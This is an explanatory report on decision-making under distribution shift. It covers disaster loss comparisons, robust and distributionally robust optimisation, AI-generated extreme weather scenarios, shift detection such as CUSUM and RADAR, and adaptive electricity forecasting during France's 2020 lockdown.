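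In Malmö, Sweden, for example, a rainstorm with a return period of about 24 years caused €6 million of damage, and a few years later one with a return period of about 135 years caused €66 million. The second storm overwhelmed the sewers in the denser parts of the city and flooded many basements. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam and developed plans to save water. The next drought lasted four years, nearly exhausted the city's water reserves and caused about €180 million of direct losses.

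Kreibich and colleagues offer two reasons why these events were so hard to manage. First, large structures such as levees and reservoirs protect up to a limit and then lose much of their effect. A sewer that can carry 50 mm of rain an hour prevents all flooding at 49 mm, but at 80 mm it leaves 30 mm undrained. Second, governments tend to improve protection after a disaster, when people give most weight to the kind of event they have just experienced, and few prepare for something worse before it happens.

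In two pairs of floods, the second did less damage even though it was more severe. Floods on the Danube in Germany and Austria peaked at 7,700 cubic metres per second in 2002 and 10,100 in 2013, but the damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the floods, the two countries had spent about €3.6 billion on levees, warnings, building rules and other measures. In Barcelona, damage from flash floods fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after the city had invested about €136 million in structures alone and improved its warnings.

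The saving from one flood did not repay the investment in either case. The Danube measures reduced damage by €1.7 billion but cost more than twice that. This comparison understates their value, because the larger flood of 2013 would probably have done more than €4 billion of damage without them, and they will also reduce damage in later floods.

The same problem affects the seven unprecedented events. A much larger storm normally does more damage even to a well-prepared city, so a rise in damage does not show that the city learned nothing. To measure what it learned, researchers would need to estimate the damage the second storm would have done to the city as it was before. Seven cases are also too few for a reliable failure rate, and the 45 pairs were not a random sample of the world's disasters.

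The study's findings are also a reason to avoid relying on a single kind of protection. Changes in flood impact correlated about equally with changes in hazard, exposure and vulnerability (0.64, 0.55 and 0.60). Changes in drought impact were clearly related only to changes in hazard and exposure. Kreibich and colleagues suggest that measures against drought may help one group at the expense of another, as when farmers irrigate with water that a town needs for drinking.

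### Have total losses risen or fallen?

Kreibich and colleagues cite estimates that, between the 1980s and 2007–2016, human vulnerability to disasters fell about 6.5-fold worldwide and economic vulnerability about fivefold. That means an exposed person became much less likely to die, and disasters destroyed a smaller share of the wealth at risk. But the total impacts of floods and droughts are still increasing in many parts of the world.

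Total losses can rise even when disasters destroy a smaller share of exposed wealth, because there is more wealth to lose. If that share falls to one-fifth of its earlier level while exposed wealth grows sixfold, total losses rise by 20%. Carlson describes a similar contrast for 1970–2000, when damage from natural disasters rose steadily but deaths did not increase overall.

Falling vulnerability is good evidence that warnings, stronger buildings and emergency services have helped. It does not rule out side effects from levees, which may have encouraged some of the building that put more wealth at risk. Some of the increase in wealth at risk would have happened anyway as populations grew and people became richer, and we cannot tell from global totals how much levees added.

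## Can decisions be made robust to conditions missing from the data?

Planners can protect against conditions that have never occurred, but only if they include them among the possibilities they plan for. Robust methods then search for the plan whose worst result across those possibilities is least bad. These methods protect much less against changes that nobody included, and planners often use the same historical record to decide how much to include.

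### Robust optimisation

In robust optimisation, planners choose a set of outcomes and ignore how likely each one is. If x is the plan, u an outcome, U the set of outcomes and C the cost, the problem is

minₓ maxᵤ C(x, u), with u in U

For each plan, the inner step (max) finds the outcome that makes the plan most expensive. The outer step (min) then picks the plan whose highest cost is lowest.

The utility in the earlier capacity example pays 1 a year for each unit of capacity and 20 for each unit of unmet demand. Suppose it considers any demand from 85 to 115 units possible. For any capacity below 115, the worst outcome is demand of 115, and one more unit of capacity costs 1 and saves 20. To minimise its worst-case cost, the utility builds 115 units. If it extends the range to 130, it builds 130, however unlikely such demand may be.

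Grid operators can still change the output of running power stations once they see the actual demand. Adaptive robust optimisation allows for this by adding a response, r, that operators choose after the outcome:

minₓ maxᵤ minᵣ C(x, u, r)

Without the last step, each station would need one fixed output that worked for every possible level of demand, which would make the plan needlessly expensive or even impossible.

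ISO New England's *ISO-NE's research recognized internationally by INFORMS* (2015) describes how the grid operator's researchers helped to develop such a method for deciding which power stations to run. According to ESIG, an association of energy-system engineers, the operator was implementing the method in its "Do Not Exceed" dispatch, which limits how much power wind farms may supply at any moment.

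A two-stage model of this kind assumes that operators know the whole day's demand before they adjust anything. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2015) instead lets operators respond hour by hour. On test systems that included a real grid with 2,736 connection points, its model could significantly outperform both two-stage models and an ordinary single-forecast model on cost and reliability.

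The set can also describe conditions other than demand. *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026) models hurricane tracks and the power lines each would disable, then looks for a schedule that copes with the worst track. The set can include a track that no hurricane has yet taken, if someone thinks to add it.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary optimisation relies on one probability distribution, and robust optimisation uses no probabilities at all. Distributionally robust optimisation lies in between. The planner chooses an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions, and looks for the plan whose worst expected cost across that set is lowest:

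minₓ max_Q E_Q[C(x, Y)], with Q in the ambiguity set

Here Y is the uncertain quantity, such as demand, and E_Q is the average under distribution Q. If the ambiguity set contains only the historical distribution P, this is ordinary optimisation. If it contains every distribution of demand between 85 and 115, the worst is the one in which demand is certain to be 115, and the answer is the same as in robust optimisation.

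The choice of set therefore determines the result. One common type contains every distribution with a given average and standard deviation, which statisticians call moments. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf worked out the best decision for this set. If demand has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, but its distribution could have any shape, the worst expected shortfall for a capacity of K is

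½[√(σ² + (K − μ)²) − (K − μ)]

The utility adds the cost of capacity to 20 times this shortfall and picks the K with the lowest total, which is

K = μ + (σ/2)(√19 − 1/√19)

The number 19 is the ratio of what an extra unit saves in a shortage (20 − 1) to what it wastes otherwise (1). With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, Scarf's rule gives a capacity of 110.3 units, compared with 108.2 if demand follows a bell curve. The worst distribution for this capacity has demand of 98.9 units in 19 years out of 20 and 121.8 in the other year.

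The extra capacity adds little cost but also brings little benefit. If demand does follow a bell curve, the expected cost rises from 110.3 to 111.0 a year. The highest expected cost across all possible shapes falls from 122.2 to 121.8.

If demand changes to an average of 108 and a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier example, a shortage is still about 41% likely in any year under Scarf's rule, compared with 49% at the original capacity. The rule protects against a wrong assumption about the shape of the demand distribution, but it still relies on the assumed average. A utility could allow for averages up to 108 and standard deviations up to 10, and the same rule would then give 128.6 units. However, the utility would have to anticipate those values and spend about 18 more in every ordinary year.

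### Sets based on distance

Another type of ambiguity set contains every distribution within a certain distance of P. The most widely used measure is the Wasserstein distance. If P is pictured as a pile of sand spread along a line of demand levels, the Wasserstein distance measures how far the sand has to move, by the most efficient route, to form another distribution. Cheng and colleagues use the root-mean-square distance that the sand travels.

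Such a set includes distributions with a higher average than P, so it can cover the change that Scarf's rule missed. The distance between two bell curves is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their averages and standard deviations, so the change in the example is a distance of √(8² + 5²) = 9.4 units. For a set of radius δ, the best capacity is 108.2 + 2.24δ.

| Ambiguity set | Capacity | Cost in an ordinary year | Chance of shortage after the change | Cost in a turbulent year |
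|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bell curve) | 108.2 | 110.3 | 49% | 185.8 |
| Scarf's rule | 110.3 | 111.0 | 41% | 169.0 |
| Wasserstein, radius 2 | 112.7 | 112.9 | 32% | 154.2 |
| Wasserstein, radius 5 | 119.4 | 119.4 | 13% | 132.1 |
| Wasserstein, radius 9.4 | 129.3 | 129.3 | 2% | 130.5 |

A radius of 5 is too small to include the turbulent distribution, but the resulting plan achieves nearly all of the saving from a radius of 9.4, at half the extra cost in ordinary years. It costs less on average than the original plan if more than about one year in seven is turbulent.

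A third measure, relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence), compares probabilities. If a recorded case has probability pᵢ in the historical data and qᵢ in the alternative, the divergence is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is infinite if the alternative gives any probability to an event that never appears in the data. A set of alternatives within a finite divergence of the data can therefore include different probabilities for recorded events, but no new events.

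*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) gives the example of a grid operator that has 100 past records of wind and solar output and wants enough reserves at least 90% of the time. To meet that target while allowing for sampling error, the operator has to hold enough reserves for all but a few of the recorded cases. This plan costs more than one without the added margin, but it is much more robust to forecast errors. However, a plan based only on records from mild weeks prepares the operator only for such weeks.

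### How large should the set be?

Analysts often choose the radius using a statistical method, the bootstrap. A computer draws many new samples from the historical record, allowing repeats, and measures how far each sample is from the original. The analyst then sets the radius so that the set includes, for example, 95% of the samples. Alternatively, analysts can hold back part of the data, try several radii and keep the one that leads to the lowest cost on the held-back data.

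Planners can also choose the radius to cover a specific change. The utility in the example might make it large enough to include a heatwave that raises average demand by 8 units. This requires a judgement about the future. The bootstrap requires only data, so in practice it is easier to defend to a regulator, though it may be less relevant to a crisis.

### A test on power station schedules

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) compared three ways of turning demand forecasts into on-off schedules. The test grid had three power stations. Two could meet demand of up to 0.75 units, and the grid needed the third, by far the most expensive, only when demand rose above that level.

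The first method imitates the schedules that would have been cheapest on each past day. The second looks for the scheduling rule with the lowest cost over those days while meeting demand on every one. The third adds a Wasserstein set around the past data and requires the rule to meet demand with a chosen probability under every distribution in the set.

The researchers trained each method on 30 artificial days. They then tested it on 30 similar days and on 30 days with higher demand, counting each unit of demand that went unmet for an hour as a cost of $1,000. The table gives totals for 30 days.

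| Method | Cost, similar days | Unmet demand, similar days | Cost, higher demand | Unmet demand, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $5,093 | 0.28 | $11,023 | 4.85 |
| Lowest past cost | $5,683 | 0.01 | $9,201 | 1.99 |
| Distributionally robust | $6,709 | 0 | $8,726 | 0.59 |

When demand rose, the robust schedule left 70% less demand unmet than the second method and 88% less than imitation. It cost 18% more than the second method on similar days and 5% less on days with higher demand. By these figures, it would be cheaper overall only if more than two-thirds of days had the higher demand.

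That result depends heavily on the assumed cost of a shortage. If unmet demand cost ten times as much and the schedules stayed the same, the robust schedule would be cheaper overall even with only about 7% of days at the higher level. A hospital might reasonably put the cost of losing power that high. The test also used a very small grid, and the researchers designed the change in demand to make the third station necessary.

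### Making scenarios that have never happened

A Wasserstein set contains distributions that nobody has observed, but it does not show what an unprecedented storm would look like. An emergency planner may need a specific scenario, with the storm's track and a list of flooded substations. Researchers now use AI to produce such scenarios in several ways.

A generative model is a program that learns a distribution from examples and produces new cases from it. Cheng and colleagues trained one on 245,472 records of power cuts in ten counties around Atlanta between 2018 and 2024. It reproduced the number of cuts in each county reasonably well, and also the main correlations between counties. These correlations matter when a utility decides where to station repair crews, because a storm that hits several counties at once leaves fewer crews free to help elsewhere.

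A model of this kind imitates the historical distribution. To produce a stress distribution, Cheng and colleagues take each ordinary scenario x and look for a changed version x′ that maximises

ℓ(x′) − |x′ − x|²/(2λ)

The first term is the loss that the changed scenario would cause under the current plan. The second is a penalty that grows with distance from the original scenario and weakens as λ increases. Suppose a scenario consists of demand and wind speed, and the loss rises by one for each unit of demand but doesn't depend on wind speed. Each stressed scenario then has the same wind speed as the original, and demand is λ units higher.

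A planner can optimise against the stressed scenarios, then stress the new plan and optimise again, since it will have different weak points. More stress does not always produce a better plan. In an investment example, Cheng and colleagues tried four values of the parameter that limits the changes, and the second-smallest performed best on later market data.

Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and came ashore in Canada. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) altered the starting weather in a forecast of Fiona to simulate a disaster in which the storm turned west and struck the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. A computer can calculate how each part of the starting weather affects this model's forecast, so it can adjust the starting weather step by step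 until the forecast approaches the desired track. A penalty kept the adjustments small.

After 1,000 steps, the simulated storm turned west and reached the coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa. It was stronger than Sandy, whose lowest pressure was 940 hPa. The method also worked on four other Atlantic hurricanes. For Fiona, most of the effect came from changes to a trough in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane, rather than from changes to the hurricane itself.

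Both of these methods can produce a severe scenario without giving its probability. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, also estimated probabilities. They ran 400 simulations of a summer in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecast which simulations were heading towards a severe heatwave. The algorithm copied those and stopped the ones less likely to produce one. It kept track of the copying, so that ten copies of one simulation did not count as ten independent summers.

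With these 400 simulations, Lancelin and colleagues estimated return periods for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest that matched those from 50,000 ordinary simulations. A set of 400 ordinary simulations was accurate only for return periods up to about 50 years. For 10,000-year heatwaves, the method produced additional examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation, although the gain in precision for the estimated probability was smaller for France.

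The AI model's own simulations gave wrong return periods even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. But the model was still good enough to rank the physics-based simulations, which then produced the heatwaves. Using the AI model for ranking and the physics-based model for simulation partly avoids the problem that AI weather models can have with events beyond their training data.

### How does anyone know the scenarios are plausible?

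Researchers can check ordinary scenarios against data they held back from the model. No such data exist for scenarios outside the historical record, so researchers have to check those indirectly.

Hakim and Agrawal ran their altered Fiona in two finer versions of NeuralGCM. The storm reached almost the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. They also found that the trough's lowest temperature at a height of about 5.5 km, −22°C, was close to the September weather-balloon records of −21°C and −23°C at two stations in Virginia, so the trough was extreme but not far outside past observations.

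They then made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather. None of the resulting storms came close to the altered Fiona in position or strength, so a storm like it is probably very unlikely to develop from those conditions, though its actual probability is unknown.

These checks leave some doubt about the storm's strength. The main model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and it put the real Fiona's pressure at 976 hPa instead of about 930–935 hPa. The finer versions come from the same family of models and may share its errors. Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating the test in a high-resolution physics-based model. The result also depends on the penalty, which they describe as an arbitrary choice. Without a penalty the pressure fell to 896 hPa, and with one ten times as strong it fell only to 950 hPa. Choosing the penalty is much like choosing the radius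 of an ambiguity set.

Lancelin and colleagues could check their probabilities because PlaSim needs little enough computing power to run 50,000 times. The check shows that the method gives the right answer for PlaSim, but they point out that it does not show how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves resemble real ones. They also ran PlaSim with an unchanging climate.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A city can use the altered Fiona to check whether its evacuation routes would flood without knowing the storm's probability. It can also add the storm to the set of outcomes in a robust optimisation, which needs no probabilities. But it cannot calculate whether a higher sea wall is worth the money without some estimate of how often such storms occur.

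Cheng and colleagues suggest judging scenarios by the decisions they lead to, for example by comparing costs in a later period that the planners did not use. They also warn that generative models are not always worthwhile. If a decision depends only on the average or a single quantile of demand, or if there is little data, a simpler method may work as well and be easier to check.

### Excessive caution

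One objection to robust methods is that planners pay for protection against extremely unlikely events. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason why Wasserstein sets can have this effect. In its simplest example, demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 units in 99% of cases and 4 units in the remaining 1%. The radius limits the average distance that probability can move to 0.15. Moving probability from 2 to 4 units is a distance of 2, so up to 7.5% of the total can move. This raises the probability of the extreme case from 1% to 8.5%, and the best amount of extra capacity from 0.5 to 1.5 units.

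Shen and colleagues planned wind, solar and storage for a small test grid using ten years of data. A scenario with very little wind and sun had a probability of 2.2% in the historical data and 15.0% in the worst-case distribution. They then added a penalty on relative entropy, which limits how many times more likely an event can become. This reduced the scenario's worst-case probability to 7.5% and cut the planned energy storage from 55 to 28 MWh.

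On later data held back for testing, the cheaper plan cost 8.5% less in normal conditions. Unmet demand in extreme conditions was almost the same, at 165 MWh a day compared with 166, so the extra storage achieved very little in this case. But adding relative entropy also restricts the worst distribution to scenarios in the data. The plan must still obey physical limits over a wider range of conditions, but the expected cost leaves out anything unprecedented, so this remedy suits events that are rare in the data better than events that are missing from it.

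Other tests suggest some robustness can be very cheap. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (2025) compares three plans for a small local network that supplies electricity and heat. A plan based on a single distribution earned $592.65 and had an 8.7% chance of cutting off some electricity. The distributionally robust plan earned only $1.68 less and reduced that chance to 0.3%. Robust optimisation removed the risk but lost $440.19.

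The amount of caution also matters in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025), a study of switching off power lines to prevent wildfires. On a test grid in July, raising the robustness level from 0.75 to 0.99 reduced the expected daily cost by about 1%, from $265,000 to around $262,000. At 0.999, the cost rose back to $265,000 in two of the four cases. These savings are so small that a different cost for power cuts or fires could easily change the ranking of the robustness levels.

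### Protection against the wrong shift

A large ambiguity set is of little use if it does not cover the kind of change that occurs. In Winter Storm Elliott, a set that covered only higher demand would have missed the larger problem, the loss of generation.

Namkoong argues in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that researchers usually choose ambiguity sets for mathematical convenience. This choice can greatly affect the decision. In the capacity example, if the utility measures Wasserstein distance as a plain average instead of a root mean square, and demand has no upper limit, the best capacity stays at 108.2 whatever the radius. A radius of δ adds 20δ to the worst expected cost of every capacity, so the utility has no reason to build more.

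Namkoong also presents an analysis of 10,000 distributionally robust models trained on census data from one US state to predict income or health insurance coverage in others. The type of model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, affected accuracy much more than the ambiguity set did. The robust methods did not reliably help even in the state where predictions were worst, and the worst-case distributions did not resemble the populations of real states.

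The kind of shift may explain part of this. Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy dropped substantially, the main cause in 80% was concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. A method that guards only against changes in the inputs will not correct for that. Census prediction differs greatly from running a grid, so the 80% figure may not apply to grids, but the general problem does.

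Namkoong proposes studying how conditions have changed and building the set around those changes. In one test, the set allowed for shifts only in selected variables, and the results depended heavily on which variables were chosen. Collecting better data sometimes helped more than improving the set. A model trained in California to predict income did better in Puerto Rico when the researchers added information on language, since the two places have different official languages. Similarly, a grid operator might find out which homes have electric heating before allowing for a wider range of demand.

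This approach still relies on past changes. It can prepare a planner for another cold spell or recession, but a new kind of disruption may affect variables that have never shifted before. Imagined scenarios, such as the altered hurricanes, can partly address this problem if they resemble the disruption that occurs.

### A set sized from history

The bootstrap measures how much estimates vary because the record is short, not how much the world might change. With 50 years of data, the utility's estimate of average demand is typically off by about 0.7 units (5/√50), while the turbulent period raises the average by 8. With 200 years of data, the typical error falls to 0.35 and the bootstrap produces an even smaller set, so the utility becomes more confident about P and prepares for a narrower range of conditions.

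Even so, a small set can sometimes help with a large shift. Pourahmadi and colleagues also tested their methods on a staffing problem with 40 employees and 20 shifts. Average demand was 40% of its peak level in the training data and 77.5% in the test data. The set's radius was only 3% of the average distance between the training and test data, so the set was far from including the new conditions. The robust schedule still reduced the average cost from $14,018 to $6,686 because it assigned more staff to every shift. A scheduler who had known the actual demand would have spent $1,685.

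More training data did not remove the robust method's advantage under high demand. The ordinary method, trained on 500 past cases, still cost 26% more than the robust method trained on 50. On days like those in the training data, however, the robust method (trained on 100 cases) cost 29% more than the ordinary one.

Two features of the test favoured the robust method. The researchers chose the radius from a list scaled to the known shift, which a hospital planning for an unknown epidemic could not do. Demand also rose, so the extra staff were useful. If it had fallen, as demand for planned operations did in spring 2020, the robust schedule would only have added cost.

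A hospital can avoid relying entirely on its own history by using evidence from elsewhere, such as admissions in a city that the epidemic reached earlier. It can also calculate the cost of several set sizes and let its managers choose. The utility's managers, for example, would decide whether to pay about 9 more in every ordinary year to save about 54 in a turbulent one. They would still have to judge how likely a turbulent year is.

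## Can a system notice a shift and adapt while the crisis is under way?

A forecasting system can often detect a shift within days and correct much of the resulting error, provided that outcomes arrive quickly and the shift lasts. Both were true of French electricity forecasting in the spring of 2020, when adaptive methods nearly halved the error in the first month of lockdown. Many disasters don't meet these requirements. A cold front, for example, can pass before a daily check raises an alarm. Fast adaptation also carries a risk, because the model can adjust to false readings from a faulty meter.

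### Adding up forecast errors

A forecast that is slightly too low every day may never produce an error large enough to attract attention. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed adding up the errors, a method that statisticians call CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If xᵢ is the latest error, measured in standard deviations of the errors in normal times, the running total is

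Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k)

The allowance k absorbs ordinary noise. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of forecasts that were too high cannot offset a later run of forecasts that are too low. When the total exceeds a threshold h, the method raises an alarm. A second total, with the signs reversed, tracks errors in the other direction. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, the documentation for a statistics program, gives a typical allowance of 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation, and a default threshold of 5.

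Suppose a grid operator's daily forecast errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and demand then starts to run 1,500 MW above the forecast on average. Each day adds about 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the total, which passes 5 after five or six days. An alarm set to go off at a single error above 3,000 MW would take about 15 days on average, because the chance of such an error is only 7% each day.

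Lower thresholds give faster alarms but more false ones. Engineers compare settings by their average run length, which SAS, a statistical software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would detect the 1,500 MW shift about a day sooner, but the operator would get a false alarm about once in 340 days instead of once in 930. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If demand ran only 500 MW above the forecast, the allowance would cancel the average error, and the total would pass 5 only through random variation, after about 38 days.

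These figures assume that the errors are independent, but hourly errors usually are not, since an unexpectedly cold evening affects several hours in a row. An operator who applied the same settings to hourly data would get many more false alarms.

### Checking the inputs

CUSUM can be applied to forecast errors only once the outcomes are known. Out-of-distribution detection compares the inputs with the training data, so it can flag unfamiliar cases before anyone acts on the forecast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several ways to do this. A detector can measure how far a new case lies from past ones, or estimate how densely past cases cluster around it. It can also use a neural network that compresses each case and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild familiar cases well, so a poor reconstruction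 suggests an unfamiliar one.

A good distance measure accounts for how the inputs vary together. Suppose that cold nights in a grid's record tend to be calm, with a correlation of −0.8 between coldness and wind speed. A night two standard deviations colder and two standard deviations calmer than average has a Mahalanobis distance, a common measure, of 2.1. An equally cold night that is two standard deviations windier than average has a distance of 6.3. Separate checks on temperature and wind would treat the two nights alike.

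Because unusual days are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If it flags 95% of unusual days and 5% of ordinary ones, and one day in 100 is unusual, only about 16% of its flags are correct. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable targets for both rates before building the detector. They also recommend deciding in advance what a flag should trigger, such as a human decision, a switch to a safe fallback or a model update. Staff who have no instructions for responding to flags may learn to ignore them, as nurses may have done with sepsis alerts.

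An input check cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, such as the one in the earlier example of a hospital in an epidemic.

### Does the shift affect the decision?

Other shifts are easy to detect but hardly matter. The utility in the capacity example built 108.2 units for demand that averaged 100. If average demand rises to 101, its expected cost rises from 110.3 to 111.5 a year. The best plan for the new conditions would cost 111.3, so switching to it would save only 0.2. In the turbulent period, switching to the best plan would save 57. With enough data, a statistical test will flag both shifts.

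Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose testing this avoidable cost directly. For an old plan z₀, it is

Δ = E_Q[f(z₀, X)] − min_z E_Q[f(z, X)]

where f is the cost of a plan under conditions X, and Q is the deployment distribution. Their method, RADAR, raises an alarm only if Δ is significantly above a tolerance, which can reflect the cost of changing plans.

Planners often have several goals and do not record how much weight they give each one. RADAR therefore first uses the old plan and the old data to find weights that would have made that plan the best choice. It then uses half of the new data to find the best plan for current conditions, and the other half to compare that plan with the old one. Using separate data for the comparison avoids the optimiser's curse, which would make the new plan look better than it is.

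In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues used pictures of clothing, footwear and accessories to represent demand in a shop that had to divide its shelf space between the three groups. A harmless shift changed the kinds of clothing in the pictures but not each group's share. A harmful shift changed the shares, so a different allocation became better, although the cost of the existing one hardly changed. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 trials with a large shift.

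| What the test looked for | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable cost (RADAR) | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average picture | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the pictures | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the existing plan's cost | 6% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that rarely flagged the harmless shift and usually detected the harmful one, but it missed the harmful shift about a third of the time.

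Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta, where the police had grouped 78 patrol areas into six zones in December 2011. A conventional test for changes in the data exceeded its alarm threshold at every check. RADAR, with a tolerance the researchers set at 20%, first raised an alarm in June 2016. The police replaced the plan in March 2019, which reduced the imbalance in workload by 43% and response times to high-priority calls by 5.8%. The improvement shows that a better plan existed by then, but not that June 2016 was the right time to start looking for one.

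The absence of an alarm does not prove that a plan is still good. A hospital in an epidemic would have much less data than the Atlanta police, who kept one plan for more than seven years. The test also depends on describing the planner's goals correctly. If different weightings of those goals explain the old plan equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether it is still adequate, more data on current conditions cannot settle the question.

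### Real changes and faulty data

A shift in a model's inputs may come from a change in the world or a fault in the data system. If a river gauge suddenly shows a lower level, the water may have fallen or the gauge may have broken. Retraining the model may help if the water has fallen, but if the gauge has broken, someone needs to repair it.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. A fall in recorded listening could mean that customers are losing interest, or that the system has failed to match customers to their listening records and has filled the gaps with zeros.

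The company learns who has cancelled only after a delay, so it has to estimate the model's current performance from older cases with known outcomes. Performance is measured by the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cancellations and false alarms. One method assumes the customers have changed and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the present ones. Another assumes only the way their data is recorded has changed and keeps the old outcomes. The table shows each method's average error when the researchers simulated different changes.

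| What changed | Assuming no change | Assuming customers changed | Assuming recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was correct. When it was wrong, the method did worse than simply assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore combine the two. They use technical records, such as logs of failed matches, to reproduce the fault in older data, then reweight the customers using only inputs that the fault did not affect. In tests with missing data, their estimates of the streaming model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 13.5 when assuming no change. The researchers had introduced the faults themselves and usually identified them for the method, so it would probably do less well in a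 real incident.

The same approach can show which repair to make first. In a 12-week simulation, one failed match affected many customers but had little effect on the predictions, while a change in how the system recorded payments did much more harm. In week 8, however, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of customers who cancelled had almost doubled in a week, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish, and the true outcomes arrived only after 37 days. A crisis can also bring this kind of sudden change.

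### Forecasting French demand during the lockdown

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, electricity forecasters did not need to detect the change, because the government had announced it. But they did not know how much demand would fall or how its daily pattern would change. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several ways to adapt a model to the new conditions. All three worked for the French electricity company EDF, whose main forecasting tool is a generalised additive model. Such a model adds up separate effects:

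demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + error

Each function f is a smooth curve that the computer fits to past data. The inputs included temperature, the time of year, the day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted a separate model for each of the 48 half-hours in a day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. During the first few weeks of lockdown, the errors of models of this kind rose from the usual 1% or so to about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

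A Kalman filter can update such a model after every new observation. Obst and colleagues kept the curves fixed but multiplied each by a coefficient that could change over time. The filter adjusts these coefficients in proportion to the latest error, and adjusts them more when their uncertainty is large relative to the noise in the data. After years of stable demand, their estimated uncertainty is very low, so the filter changes them very little.

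The researchers solved this by adding a break. At the start of the lockdown, they greatly increased the uncertainty that the filter assigned to the coefficients, so it put more weight on new observations. Suppose demand suddenly falls by 6 GW and stays there. If the filter gives its old estimate the weight of 19 days of data, the forecast will still be 4.75 GW too high after five days. If the break reduces that weight to one day, the forecast will be only 1 GW too high.

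Fine-tuning changes the curves themselves. It adjusts the old model's parameters in a small number of steps, usually 50–100, to fit the data since the lockdown began. Stopping early keeps most of what the model learned from earlier years. The main changes were in how the model used the previous day's demand. In normal times, demand rises sharply from Sunday to Monday, but during the lockdown every day was more like a Saturday, so fine-tuning had to remove that rise from the forecasts.

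### Learning from Italy

Neither method could do much on the first day because there was no French lockdown data. Italy had begun its national lockdown a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a model of Italian demand and measured how its parameters changed. They then applied the same changes to the French model, scaled for the difference in demand between the two countries. On 16 and 17 March, the resulting forecast had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the unadapted model.

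This advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the model based on Italy had almost twice the error of the unadapted model. The Italian data were most useful while France had little data of its own.

The researchers also combined the forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combination. They included a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. It was inaccurate by itself, but it usually predicted too little demand when the others predicted too much. For example, if one forecast is 4 GW too high and another is 6 GW too low, weights of 60% and 40% cancel the error.

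The table shows average errors as a percentage of demand. The lockdown methods have no results for the first period.

| Method | 1 September–15 March | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, not adapted | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
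| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian changes, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination, without the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination, with the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter values are for the version whose coefficients could also drift a little each day. Adding the break reduced that version's error by about a quarter in the first month. Even the best combination had twice its earlier error that month, but from mid-April it was almost as accurate as before.

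Forecasters might have done less well in real time. Obst and colleagues ran the test afterwards, using actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. They also knew that lockdown days resembled Saturdays, which made the Saturday forecast an obvious addition. But they compared all the methods on the same data, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact errors. Electricity demand is an unusually favourable case for adapting, because forecasters know the outcome within a day and the lockdown lasted for weeks.

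### Adjusting the range of a forecast

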